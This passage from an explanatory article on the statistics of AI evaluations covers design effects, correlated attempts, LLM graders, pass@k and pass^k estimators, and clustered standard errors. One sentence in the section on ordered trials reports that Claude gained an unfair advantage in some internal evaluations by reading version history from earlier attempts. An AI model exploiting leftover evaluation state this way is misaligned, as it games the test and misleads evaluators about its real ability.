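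The usual standard error of 0.049 is correct for an evaluator who wants only the θ of the group at hand, such as the pass probability of the model version that the provider happened to serve. But the count does not give a trustworthy error bar for the mean across groups.

### What counts from several groups add

With many groups, two trials in each are enough to estimate ρ. By the definition of correlation, two trials from the same group both pass with probability μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). The evaluator can estimate μ from the overall pass rate and this probability from the proportion of groups with two passes, then solve for ρ.

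One trial per group is not enough to estimate the correlation, however many groups there are, because the correlation depends on the average of θ² and single trials determine only the average of θ. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that the counts from n attempts per task determine the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, and in general nothing beyond them.

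Correlation within groups also affects how much the number of passes varies from group to group. Suppose there are 200 trials in 20 groups of 10, with μ = 0.6. If the trials are independent, the number of passes in a group has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the chance that a group is unanimous (all passes or all fails) is less than 1%. Under a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the chance of a unanimous group is 38%, so an evaluator would expect seven or eight unanimous groups out of 20. Either model could produce the same total of 120 passes.

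### The design effect

The loss of precision from correlation follows from adding up variances and covariances. Each outcome has variance μ(1 − μ), and each pair of outcomes from the same group has covariance ρμ(1 − μ). A group of m trials has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. The variance of its number of passes is therefore

mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

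If the groups are independent and the same size, their variances add. Dividing the total by the square of the number of trials n gives

variance of the pass rate = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent trials. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, and n divided by the design effect is the effective number of trials. The derivation uses only the correlation, so it does not require a beta distribution.

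For 200 trials in 20 groups of 10, with ρ = 0.5 and a pass rate of 60%, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 36 independent trials. The standard error is 0.081 instead of the 0.035 given by the formula for independent trials. The normal 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.76 instead of from 0.53 to 0.67.

More trials in the same groups would help very little. Adding 10 trials to each group would bring the total to 400 but raise the design effect to 10.5, leaving about 38 effective trials. Adding 20 new groups of 10 instead would give about 73 effective trials for the same total. As m grows, the effective number of trials per group approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 no group can provide more than two effective trials.

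For a single group of 100 trials, the design effect rises from 1 to 100 as ρ goes from 0 to 1. With 60 passes, the standard error therefore ranges from 0.049 to 0.49, and we can't tell from the count where in that range it falls.

The formula also works for small negative correlations. In the example of 100 tasks chosen from a benchmark of 500, ρ is −1/499 and all the outcomes form one group, so the design effect is 1 − 99/499, or 0.80. The pass rate estimates the system's score on the full benchmark more precisely than 100 independent trials would, because the evaluator already has results for a fifth of the tasks.

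### Correlation between repeated attempts

The most familiar groups in AI evaluation are repeated attempts at the same task, which agree more often than chance because some tasks are harder than others. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran language models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the 53 easiest questions, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 22.7% and an intraclass correlation of 0.561. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.561, or about 36, so the 3,392 trials estimate performance on questions of this type about as precisely as 93 independent trials would.

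One of the formulas Mustahsan and colleagues recommend is the standard error for independent trials. It would give an interval of ±1.4 percentage points here, but they report ±8.7 points, which is close to what the design effect implies.

They also describe an intraclass correlation of 0.75 or more as good reliability. This is consistent with the large loss of precision that correlation causes. If attempts at a task nearly always agree, one attempt is a reliable guide to how the system does on that task, so a second adds little.

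Whether correlation widens the error bar depends on the quantity being estimated. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, and on average about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Treating all the runs as independent produced an interval that was about half the correct width for generalized accuracy and about twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy.

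The second error arises because the 99 problems are fixed when the estimand is benchmark accuracy, so differences between problems contribute no uncertainty. Only the variation between runs of the same problem remains. It is a fraction 1 − ρ of the total, so the variance of the pass rate is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/n. If the 20 groups of 10 are tasks, the standard error is 0.024 for benchmark accuracy and 0.081 for generalized accuracy. The formula for independent trials gives 0.035, which is wrong for both estimands.

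### Repeated judgments by language models

Evaluators often use a language model as a grader, and some have it judge the same answer several times, hoping its errors will average out. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this repetition helps. In their study, a trial is one judgment by the grader, and a group is all the repeated judgments of one answer.

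They took 250 items from VerifyBench, a benchmark for graders, and from its harder version. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a human label for whether the two answers agree. Seven openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. One prompt was the benchmark's own, another also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third withheld the reference answer. The models chose words with some randomness, so repeated judgments could differ.

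Pooling all items would have overstated the correlation. A perfect grader, for example, accepts every correct answer ten times and rejects every incorrect one ten times, so its pooled judgments have an intraclass correlation of 1, but they agree only because the grader is right. Zhang and Martinez therefore computed the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers, then averaged the two, weighted by number of items. Within each set, they divided the observed variance of the acceptance rate across items by the variance that ten independent judgments would produce. The two models that reason at length by default seemed to have much higher correlations than the others when all items were pooled, but the difference disappeared once they separated correct from incorrect answers.

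On the main version of VerifyBench, where half the answers are correct, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten judgments of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These are some of the results under the benchmark's own prompt:

| Grader | Design effect | Intraclass correlation | Effective judgments out of 10 | Limit with unlimited judgments |
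|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.53 | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.46 | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gemma-4-26B | 8.90 | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| gemma-3-1b | 8.96 | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The last column assumes that the correlation would stay the same with more judgments, which the study did not test. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size. The graders' difficulty ratings accounted for little of the correlation, perhaps because the graders rated nearly every item as easy.

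The correlation also biases estimates of how often a grader errs. Without human labels, analysts can fit a model that treats the correct label as unknown and infers error rates from the agreement among repeated judgments. If the model assumes that judgments are independent, a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers would accept the same wrong answer ten times out of ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The fitted model therefore classifies unanimous mistakes as correct judgments. Zhang and Martinez found that this method underestimated the sum of the two error rates (accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones) in all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and benchmark version. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

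Replacing the independent-trials model with a beta-binomial model raised the coverage for that rate to 90% on the main version of VerifyBench and made the intervals about 12 times as wide. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten judgments per item, the beta-binomial estimate of the summed error rates was still 0.19 below the true value of 0.25. A majority vote over ten judgments was also no more accurate than a single judgment at that correlation, although it raised accuracy from 86% to nearly 100% when the judgments were independent.

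The study covers one family of benchmarks and one sampling setting, and Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their figures apply to other tasks or to commercial models. It does show that repeated queries to a grader can add almost no independent evidence, and that an analyst needs the separate counts to detect this.

### When the order matters

When trials are correlated because of events in time, they are no longer exchangeable. Anthropic warns that files or cached data left over from one attempt can affect the next. In some internal evaluations, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Servers can also cause correlation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a setup in which up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's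 engineers also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, but did not measure the effect.

The simplest model of such dependence is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a pass depends only on the previous outcome. Let α be the probability of a pass after a pass, and β the probability of a pass after a fail. The probability of a record is then

P(first outcome) × α^PP (1 − α)^PF β^FP (1 − β)^FF,

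where PP is the number of times a pass follows a pass, PF the number of times a fail follows a pass, and so on. By the factorization theorem, the first outcome and these four transition counts are sufficient. The success count is not.

Consider two invented logs, each with 100 attempts in sequence and 60 passes, and each starting and ending with a pass:

| Transition | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
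| Pass to pass | 35 | 53 |
| Pass to fail | 24 | 6 |
| Fail to pass | 24 | 6 |
| Fail to fail | 16 | 34 |

In log A, the system passes about 59% of the time after a pass and 60% after a fail, as one would expect from independent trials. In log B, the figures are 90% and 15%. Log B is more than ten trillion times as probable under the best-fitting Markov chain as under the best-fitting model of independent trials. For log A, the two models fit equally well.

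For a chain that has settled into its long-run behaviour, neighbouring outcomes have correlation α − β, and outcomes k places apart have correlation (α − β)ᵏ. Summing these correlations over a long record multiplies the variance of the pass rate by about

(1 + α − β)/(1 − α + β).

For log B, α − β is about 0.75 and the factor is about 7. The standard error of the pass rate is about 0.13, compared with 0.049 if the trials were independent.

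This correlation fades as attempts get further apart, unlike the correlation within an exchangeable group, so making ten times as many attempts would reduce the standard error from 0.13 to about 0.04. In a single exchangeable group with ρ = 0.5 and a mean of 0.6, the standard error for the mean across groups would stay above 0.34 however many attempts the evaluator made.

Diaconis and Freedman extended de Finetti's theorem to this setting. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) reviews their result. A sequence is Markov exchangeable if any two records with the same first outcome and the same transition counts have the same probability. An infinite Markov exchangeable sequence that keeps returning to its starting state is a mixture of Markov chains. The earlier proof of sufficiency also applies here, because given the first outcome and the transition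 counts, all matching records are equally likely, whatever the parameters.

The two-state chain describes a server fault only roughly. While the server is working, an attempt may fail because the task was too hard, and that failure does not make the next attempt more likely to fail. A long run of fails is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the same number of fail-to-fail transitions scattered through the log. Transition counts do not distinguish the two patterns, so the evaluator needs the full sequence, preferably with times and error messages.

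Many evaluations do not record the order of attempts. Zhou and colleagues submitted their runs in batches, and the run numbers identified requests but did not show when the provider processed them. They acknowledge that they could not have detected drift over time. Anthropic advises starting each attempt from a clean environment and running public coding evaluations at several times and on different days. If the conditions on different days are independent, an evaluator can treat each day's attempts as a group and estimate the standard error from the spread of the daily pass rates, without modeling how one attempt affects the next.

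## Repeated attempts on tasks of unequal difficulty

A pooled count adds up the passes from every task, easy or hard. Two systems can have the same pooled count but differ greatly in how often a retry helps, how reliably they repeat a success and how precisely the evaluation measures them. The pass count for each task is enough to estimate all three.

### Two systems with the same pass rate

Suppose an evaluator runs two systems ten times on each of ten tasks. The first system has a 60% chance of passing each task on each run. The second always passes six of the tasks and always fails the remaining four. Both have an expected pass rate of 60%.

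Let θ now be the pass probability on a single task, and suppose that attempts at that task are independent. Then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ, because (1 − θ)ᵏ is the probability that all k fail. Similarly, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass, is θᵏ. For a benchmark, the evaluator averages these quantities over the tasks.

| Quantity | Inconsistent system | All-or-nothing system |
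|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| pass@10 | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| pass^2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| pass^10 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

A programmer who can check solutions with a test suite would prefer the inconsistent system, because a few retries nearly always produce a correct one. A company that wants an agent to process refunds unsupervised would prefer the all-or-nothing system and give it only the six kinds of request it can handle.

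Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks ten times and pass 60 of the 100 trials. Their pooled counts are identical, but an evaluator can tell them apart from the counts per task. The inconsistent system might pass 7, 5, 6, 8, 6, 4, 6, 7, 5 and 6 trials on the ten tasks, while the other passes all ten trials on six tasks and none on the remaining four.

Calculating pass@2 from the pooled rate gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for both systems, which is wrong for the all-or-nothing system. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, using the pooled rate overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k for every k above 1.

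Real systems can differ almost as sharply. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model made 20 attempts at every task, and a program checked whether the company's records ended in the right state. Two of the models had nearly the same pass rate:

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
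|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed 0 times out of 20 | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 129 | 408 |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |

### Variance between and within tasks

The same pair of invented systems shows why a pass rate has no single standard error. Suppose the tasks are a random sample from a population in which θ has mean μ and variance τ². The variance of one outcome on a randomly chosen task splits into two parts:

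μ(1 − μ) = τ² + average of θ(1 − θ).

This holds because τ² is the average of θ² minus μ², and the average of θ(1 − θ) is μ minus the average of θ², so they add up to μ(1 − μ). The between-task part, τ², measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, and the within-task part, the average of θ(1 − θ), measures how much repeated attempts at the same task disagree. The pass rate determines their sum but not the size of each part. The sum is 0.24 for both systems, but it is entirely within-task variance for the inconsistent system and entirely between-task variance for the all-or-nothing system.

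With n attempts at each of M tasks, the variance of the pass rate is

τ²/M + [average of θ(1 − θ)]/(Mn).

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula, which is the design-effect formula in another form, with τ² equal to ρμ(1 − μ). For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so the first term drops out. The standard errors for the two systems are therefore:

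| Estimand | Inconsistent system | All-or-nothing system |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.049 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy | 0.049 | 0.155 |

The standard error of zero is correct, because another hundred attempts at the same ten tasks would again produce exactly 60 passes. The 0.155 is √(0.24/10), because repeated attempts by the all-or-nothing system add no information and the evaluator has only ten observations about the wider population of tasks. The formula for independent trials gives 0.049 in all four cases. If the evaluator had instead made one attempt at each of 100 tasks from the population, the standard error for generalized accuracy would have been 0.049 for both systems.

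To estimate the standard error for generalized accuracy, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the M task pass rates by √M. That standard deviation already includes random variation between attempts, so no second term is needed. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator estimates the variance of the overall pass rate by computing p(1 − p)/(n − 1) for each task, averaging the results and dividing by M. Here p is the task's observed pass rate and n is its number of attempts, which must be at least two.

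The formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 0.49 percentage points for both GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues report standard errors across tasks of 2.03 points for Astra and 1.55 for Kimi-K3. From these figures, the split above gives standard errors for benchmark accuracy of about 0.19 points for Astra and 0.36 for Kimi-K3. Astra's outcomes vary more from task to task and less from attempt to attempt than Kimi-K3's, so its score is a less precise estimate of performance on new tasks but a more precise estimate of performance on these 507.

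### Mixed models

In February 2026 NIST published a longer treatment of the two estimands as AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compared several ways to calculate accuracy and its uncertainty. They used simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages).

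The simplest method averages the results over the questions and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators could narrow the latter by running more attempts per question. NIST also found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a model can be clearly better on the benchmark's questions with only weak evidence that it would do better on similar ones.

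Keller and colleagues found that generalized linear mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, with estimates similar to those from plain averages. These models typically treat the log-odds of a pass, log(θ/(1 − θ)), as the sum of a term for the AI system and a term for the question. They treat the question terms as random draws from a distribution of assumed shape, usually normal. They are closely related to the item response models used in educational testing.

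The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies and how it combines with a system's ability. NIST therefore limits its claim to models that are "well specified" and notes that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, a narrow interval may be worse than a wide one.

Mixed models also estimate how much of the variance is between questions and how much is between attempts at the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether logical arguments are valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the logic questions, and results on each one were more consistent across attempts. The table task was therefore closer to the all-or-nothing pattern than the logic task, which was closer to the inconsistent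 one.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a system passes c of its n attempts at a task. A crude way to estimate pass@k is to look only at the first k attempts and record a 1 if any of them passed. This has the right expected value, but it wastes the other n − k attempts. The Rao–Blackwell theorem offers a remedy, which is to average the crude estimate over every order of outcomes with the same count. Any set of k attempts is then equally likely to come first. There are C(n, k) such sets, of which C(n − c, k) contain only fails and C(c, k) contain only passes. The estimators are therefore

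pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, k) is 0 if a is less than k. Both are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the evaluation they average out to the true values. For a task with 6 passes in 10 attempts, pass@2 comes to 1 − 6/45 = 0.87 and pass^2 to 15/45 = 0.33. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu credit the pass@k estimator to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues, which introduced the programming model Codex, and the pass^k estimator to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents by Shunyu Yao and colleagues.

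The variance of these estimators depends on how much the sets overlap. Two sets of k attempts, chosen at random from the same n, share r attempts with probability C(k, r)C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k). All the attempts in both sets pass with probability θ²ᵏ⁻ʳ, because the shared ones count only once. The variance of the pass^k estimator for one task is therefore the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

[C(k, r)C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] × (θ²ᵏ⁻ʳ − θ²ᵏ).

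Replacing θ with 1 − θ gives the variance for pass@k. For the inconsistent system, the standard error of pass@2 is 0.13 on one task and 0.041 on the ten-task benchmark.

Inserting the observed rate for each task, c/n, into θᵏ gives an estimate that is too high on average, because θᵏ curves upwards and lucky counts raise it by more than unlucky counts lower it. With 20 attempts at a task on which θ is 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, but this estimate averages 0.26. Li and colleagues still used it, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k passes and so hardly distinguishes models on difficult tasks. They report a pass^20 of 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. The unbiased estimate, which is the share of tasks with 20 passes in 20 attempts, is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The two estimates differ more for Kimi-K3, which had far more tasks with mixed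 results.

An evaluator can always use these formulas to describe the recorded attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers ten runs on each of 500 tasks, presents pass@k as the fraction of tasks solved at least once if k of the recorded attempts are picked at random. Using the formulas to predict the result of k new attempts requires conditional independence, which means that once a task's θ is fixed, the outcome of one attempt does not change the probabilities for another.

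The provider in the earlier example assigns each customer to a model version with a pass probability of 0.9 or 0.3. Two attempts by one customer both fail with probability (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, so pass@2 is 0.75. Attempts by two different customers both fail with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so pass@2 is 0.84. An evaluator who makes all the attempts from one account will estimate pass@2 as 0.75 on average. Li and colleagues reset the database and the tools before every attempt to avoid another kind of dependence between attempts.

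*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder violation, in which evaluators use the number of test cases that one program must pass as n. The test results all come from a single attempt, so they contain no information about how a second attempt would do.

Training can change one of these measures and leave another almost unchanged. Milletarì and Kundu compared an openly available model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, on the same 507 business tasks. Fine-tuning raised the pass rate in all five business areas, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. At k = 5 the two versions no longer differed significantly in pass@k, and at k = 20 they were almost indistinguishable, while pass^k was higher after training. The new version had mostly become more consistent on tasks that the old one could already do sometimes. It also did worse on some tasks, which the averages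 did not show. In banking support, the pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the new version passed less often on 28 of the 104 tasks and more often on 69. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero on only 46 tasks.

### What a fixed number of attempts can determine

Neither estimator works when k is larger than n, because there are no sets of k attempts to choose from. Many evaluators would like to know pass@1,000 without running a thousand attempts per task. Singh and Singh proved that, in general, a large number of tasks cannot make up for a small number of attempts per task.

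With one attempt at each task, the evaluator learns only the average of θ, the probability that the system solves a given task. Even with a million tasks, the evaluator could not tell whether a system with a 60% pass rate has a 60% chance of solving each task, for a pass@2 of 0.84, or always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, for a pass@2 of 0.60.

More attempts per task push the limit back but do not remove it. With n attempts, the proportion of tasks with c passes has expected value

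C(n, c) × average of θᶜ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

This contains no power of θ above the nth when multiplied out, so the counts depend only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, known as the first n moments. Conversely, the unbiased estimators of pass^1 to pass^n recover each of these moments. Calculating pass@k requires the average of (1 − θ)ᵏ, which involves the moments up to the kth, so the counts determine pass@k when k is at most n. For every larger k, Singh and Singh construct two distributions of θ that have the same first n moments but different values of pass@k.

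They illustrate the problem with 64 attempts per task, but three attempts are enough to show it. In one population θ is uniform between 0 and 1. In the other, half of the tasks have θ = 0.211 and half have θ = 0.789. These two distributions share their first three moments, and in both populations a task is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 passes. Their values of pass@k then drift apart:

| Attempts allowed, k | pass@k, uniform θ | pass@k, two values of θ |
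|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.990 | all but about 1 in 41 billion |

The 60% systems are among the exceptions. If an evaluator made two attempts at each of an unlimited number of tasks, the results would give the averages of θ and θ², and therefore the variance of θ. If the variance is zero, every task has θ = 0.6. If no task has one pass and one fail, every θ is 0 or 1. In both cases only one distribution of θ fits the counts, so the counts determine pass@k for every k.

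The theorem applies when tasks are drawn at random from a population and the evaluator uses only the overall distribution of counts. On a fixed benchmark with labelled tasks, each task's count is direct evidence about that task's θ, and Singh and Singh say their result does not apply there. Even so, a nearly impossible task is hard to distinguish from an impossible one from a few attempts. A task with θ = 0.001 has a 98% chance of no passes in 16 attempts, but a 63% chance of at least one pass in a thousand.

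The limit also affects decisions other than forecasts of pass@k. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) studies how to weight several language models that vote on an answer. In a simplified case where the evaluator must choose which of two models to favour, some risk of the wrong choice remains even with infinitely many questions, because the counts depend only on a fixed number of moments. Only more answers per question reduce this remaining risk.

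### A test with 10,000 attempts per task

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the tasks. Singh and Singh measured it using public data from an earlier study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, in which Llama 3 models attempted each task 10,000 times. They treated each task's pass rate over those attempts as its true θ and calculated the distribution of counts that an unlimited number of such tasks would produce with only 16 or 64 attempts each. They then found the smallest and largest failure rates at k = 1,000 (1 minus pass@1,000) among all distributions of θ that would produce the same distribution of counts.

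| Tasks and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

With 16 attempts per task, the larger model's failure rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, is uncertain by a factor of about 2,600. With 64 attempts, the ranges on MATH are about 3% wide, and those on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CodeContests (programming contests) are nearly single points.

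The ambiguity comes mainly from tasks that the model passes occasionally. A task with θ = 0.003 has only a 5% chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts, but a 95% chance in 1,000. Such tasks do not always cause ambiguity. In GSM8K, only one of the 127 tasks had a pass rate below 0.2, and the model passed it 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That task accounts for essentially all the failures at k = 1,000, and its pass rate is so far from the others that the counts from 64 attempts are enough to distinguish it. The easy tasks also matter. When Singh and Singh kept nine hard tasks fixed in an invented benchmark and varied only the other 119, the relative width of the range from 16 attempts changed by a factor of 28.

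The narrow range for CodeContests depends on the convention of setting θ to exactly zero for the 87 of its 140 tasks that the model never passed in 10,000 attempts. Adding half a pass and half a fail to every task's record instead lowers the failure rate from 0.713 to 0.678, well outside the range in the table.

The ranges also assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly. With a real benchmark of about 130 tasks, the uncertainty is much greater. A cautious interval uses only the failure rate at n, which is the fraction of tasks with no passes in n attempts. The failure rate at a larger k is at most this rate and at least this rate raised to the power k/n. For the larger model on MATH with 16 attempts, the typical 95% interval calculated this way runs from practically zero to 0.275.

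### Forecasts that rely on a model

Evaluators can still forecast pass@1,000 from a few attempts if they assume a shape for the distribution of θ. A beta distribution, for instance, has two parameters, so its first two moments determine the rest. Singh and Singh fitted one to the counts from 64 attempts and compared its forecasts with the smoothed data from 10,000 attempts. The forecast failure rate was 6% too high on CodeContests and 33% and 43% too high on the two MATH sets. On GSM8K it was about 200 times too low, because a beta distribution that fits 126 easy tasks assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one.

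More flexible models may do better. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to five attempts per task, and its estimates closely track a reference built from 80 attempts per task. This is good evidence for the model on that benchmark and over that range, but five attempts per task determine only the first five moments of the distribution of pass rates across tasks. Any information beyond those moments comes from the shape the model assumes. A mixed model that assumes question difficulty is normally distributed has the same limitation.

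Singh and Singh do not object to such forecasts, but they recommend that evaluators report three things separately: direct estimates for k up to n, the range of values the counts allow for larger k, and any forecast, along with the model used to make it and that model's record on held-out data. Their theorem assumes the same number of attempts at every task, so an evaluator who gives tasks extra attempts because of earlier failures needs a different analysis.

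## Tasks built from shared templates

Benchmark developers often make many tasks from each of a small number of templates. A system that can solve one version can usually solve the others, so results on these tasks tend to agree, much as repeated attempts at one task do. The total number of passes is then weaker evidence about performance on tasks in general than the same total from unrelated tasks would be, and the evaluator needs to keep the number of passes for each template.

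### How tasks come to share a source

A template for school arithmetic might read: "[Name] buys [a] boxes of [b] pencils and gives away [c]. How many pencils are left?" Filling the blanks at random produces thousands of problems with different answers, but all of them require multiplying and then subtracting. A system that takes those two steps passes nearly every version, while one that adds at the end instead of subtracting fails nearly all of them.

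Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks that weren't built from a template. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The mathematics benchmark MGSM contains the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. Statisticians call a group of observations with a common source a cluster.

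*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is an industrial maintenance benchmark built from 118 rules that engineers had written to link sensor readings to likely faults. Several combinations of readings can trigger a rule, and each rule lists several things for a technician to check. A program turned these combinations into multiple-choice questions with varying wrong answers. The benchmark includes 5,180 questions that ask for the right action, about 44 per rule.

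An experiment with altered questions suggests why a model's answers to questions made from the same rule agree. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the conditions, changing "above" to "below", so that the original answer no longer followed, and added the option "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score on the benchmark, still chose the original answer 63% of the time. A model that recognises the rule but ignores the details will tend to give the same answer, right or wrong, to every question made from that rule.

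### The count for each template

Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each task. The earlier result for groups of correlated trials then applies, with templates as the groups. If the templates are independent of each other and the tasks within each template are exchangeable, the numbers of passes and tasks in each template are together sufficient, but the total number of passes is not.

An evaluator who also regards the templates as exchangeable can drop their names and keep only the number of templates with each pass count. If the templates differ in size, the evaluator also needs to keep each template's size with its count.

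The assumption that tasks from one template are exchangeable is reasonable when a program fills the blanks at random with numbers of similar size. It fails when the evaluator could have known beforehand that some versions are harder. For instance, a model may do worse in Swahili than in German on most MGSM problems. A total over ten languages would not show this, so the evaluator should also keep the outcome for each language. If the model attempts each task repeatedly, the evaluator should keep the count for each task and a label for its template, because tasks from one template may still differ in pass probability.

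### A worked example with 20 templates

Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 50 tasks each, and a system attempts each task once. It passes all 50 tasks from 12 of the templates and none from the other 8. It therefore passes 600 of the 1,000 tasks, and the formula for independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 0.015. The 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.63.

If the claim concerns tasks from new templates, this interval is far too narrow. All 50 tasks from each template had the same result, so the evaluator has 20 observations, of which 12 are passes and 8 are fails. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 0.11, and the Wilson interval is 0.39 to 0.78. Writing another 1,000 tasks from the same 20 templates would not narrow it.

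The claim might instead concern only new tasks from these same 20 templates, for example if they cover every type of form that a company's system will process. Uncertainty then comes only from how the system would do on other versions of these templates. Within each template, all 50 versions gave the same result, so the estimated standard error is zero. That is slightly too low, because a template with a 98% pass probability would produce 50 passes out of 50 more than a third of the time. Starting from a uniform distribution for each template's pass probability and updating it on the 50 outcomes gives a standard error of about 0.004 for the average.

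| Population of the claim | Standard error |
|---|---|
| New tasks from the same 20 templates | about 0.004 |
| New tasks from new templates | about 0.11 |
| Formula for 1,000 independent trials | 0.015 |

The usual formula gives too large a value for one claim and too small a value for the other. If the system had passed 30 out of 50 on nearly every template, its total would have been the same, and 0.015 would have been about right for both claims.

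### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a clustered standard error whenever questions come in related groups. The usual variance adds up the squared deviation of each outcome from the overall pass rate p. The clustered version also adds, for every pair of outcomes in the same cluster, the product of their deviations. The product is positive when both tasks pass or both fail and negative when one passes and the other fails. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the squares and products within a cluster combine into a single square. If template t has mₜ tasks and sₜ passes, and there are n tasks in all, the formula becomes

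clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over templates of (sₜ − mₜp)²].

An evaluator can calculate the standard error from the number of passes and tasks in each template. In the worked example, a template that matched the overall rate would have 30 passes. Twelve templates exceed that by 20 and eight fall short by 30, so the sum of squares is 12 × 400 + 8 × 900 = 12,000. Its square root is 109.5, and dividing by the 1,000 tasks gives 0.11. The formula assumes that the templates are independent and fairly numerous, but not that they all have the same internal correlation.

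Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. The last column here gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
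| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 700 |

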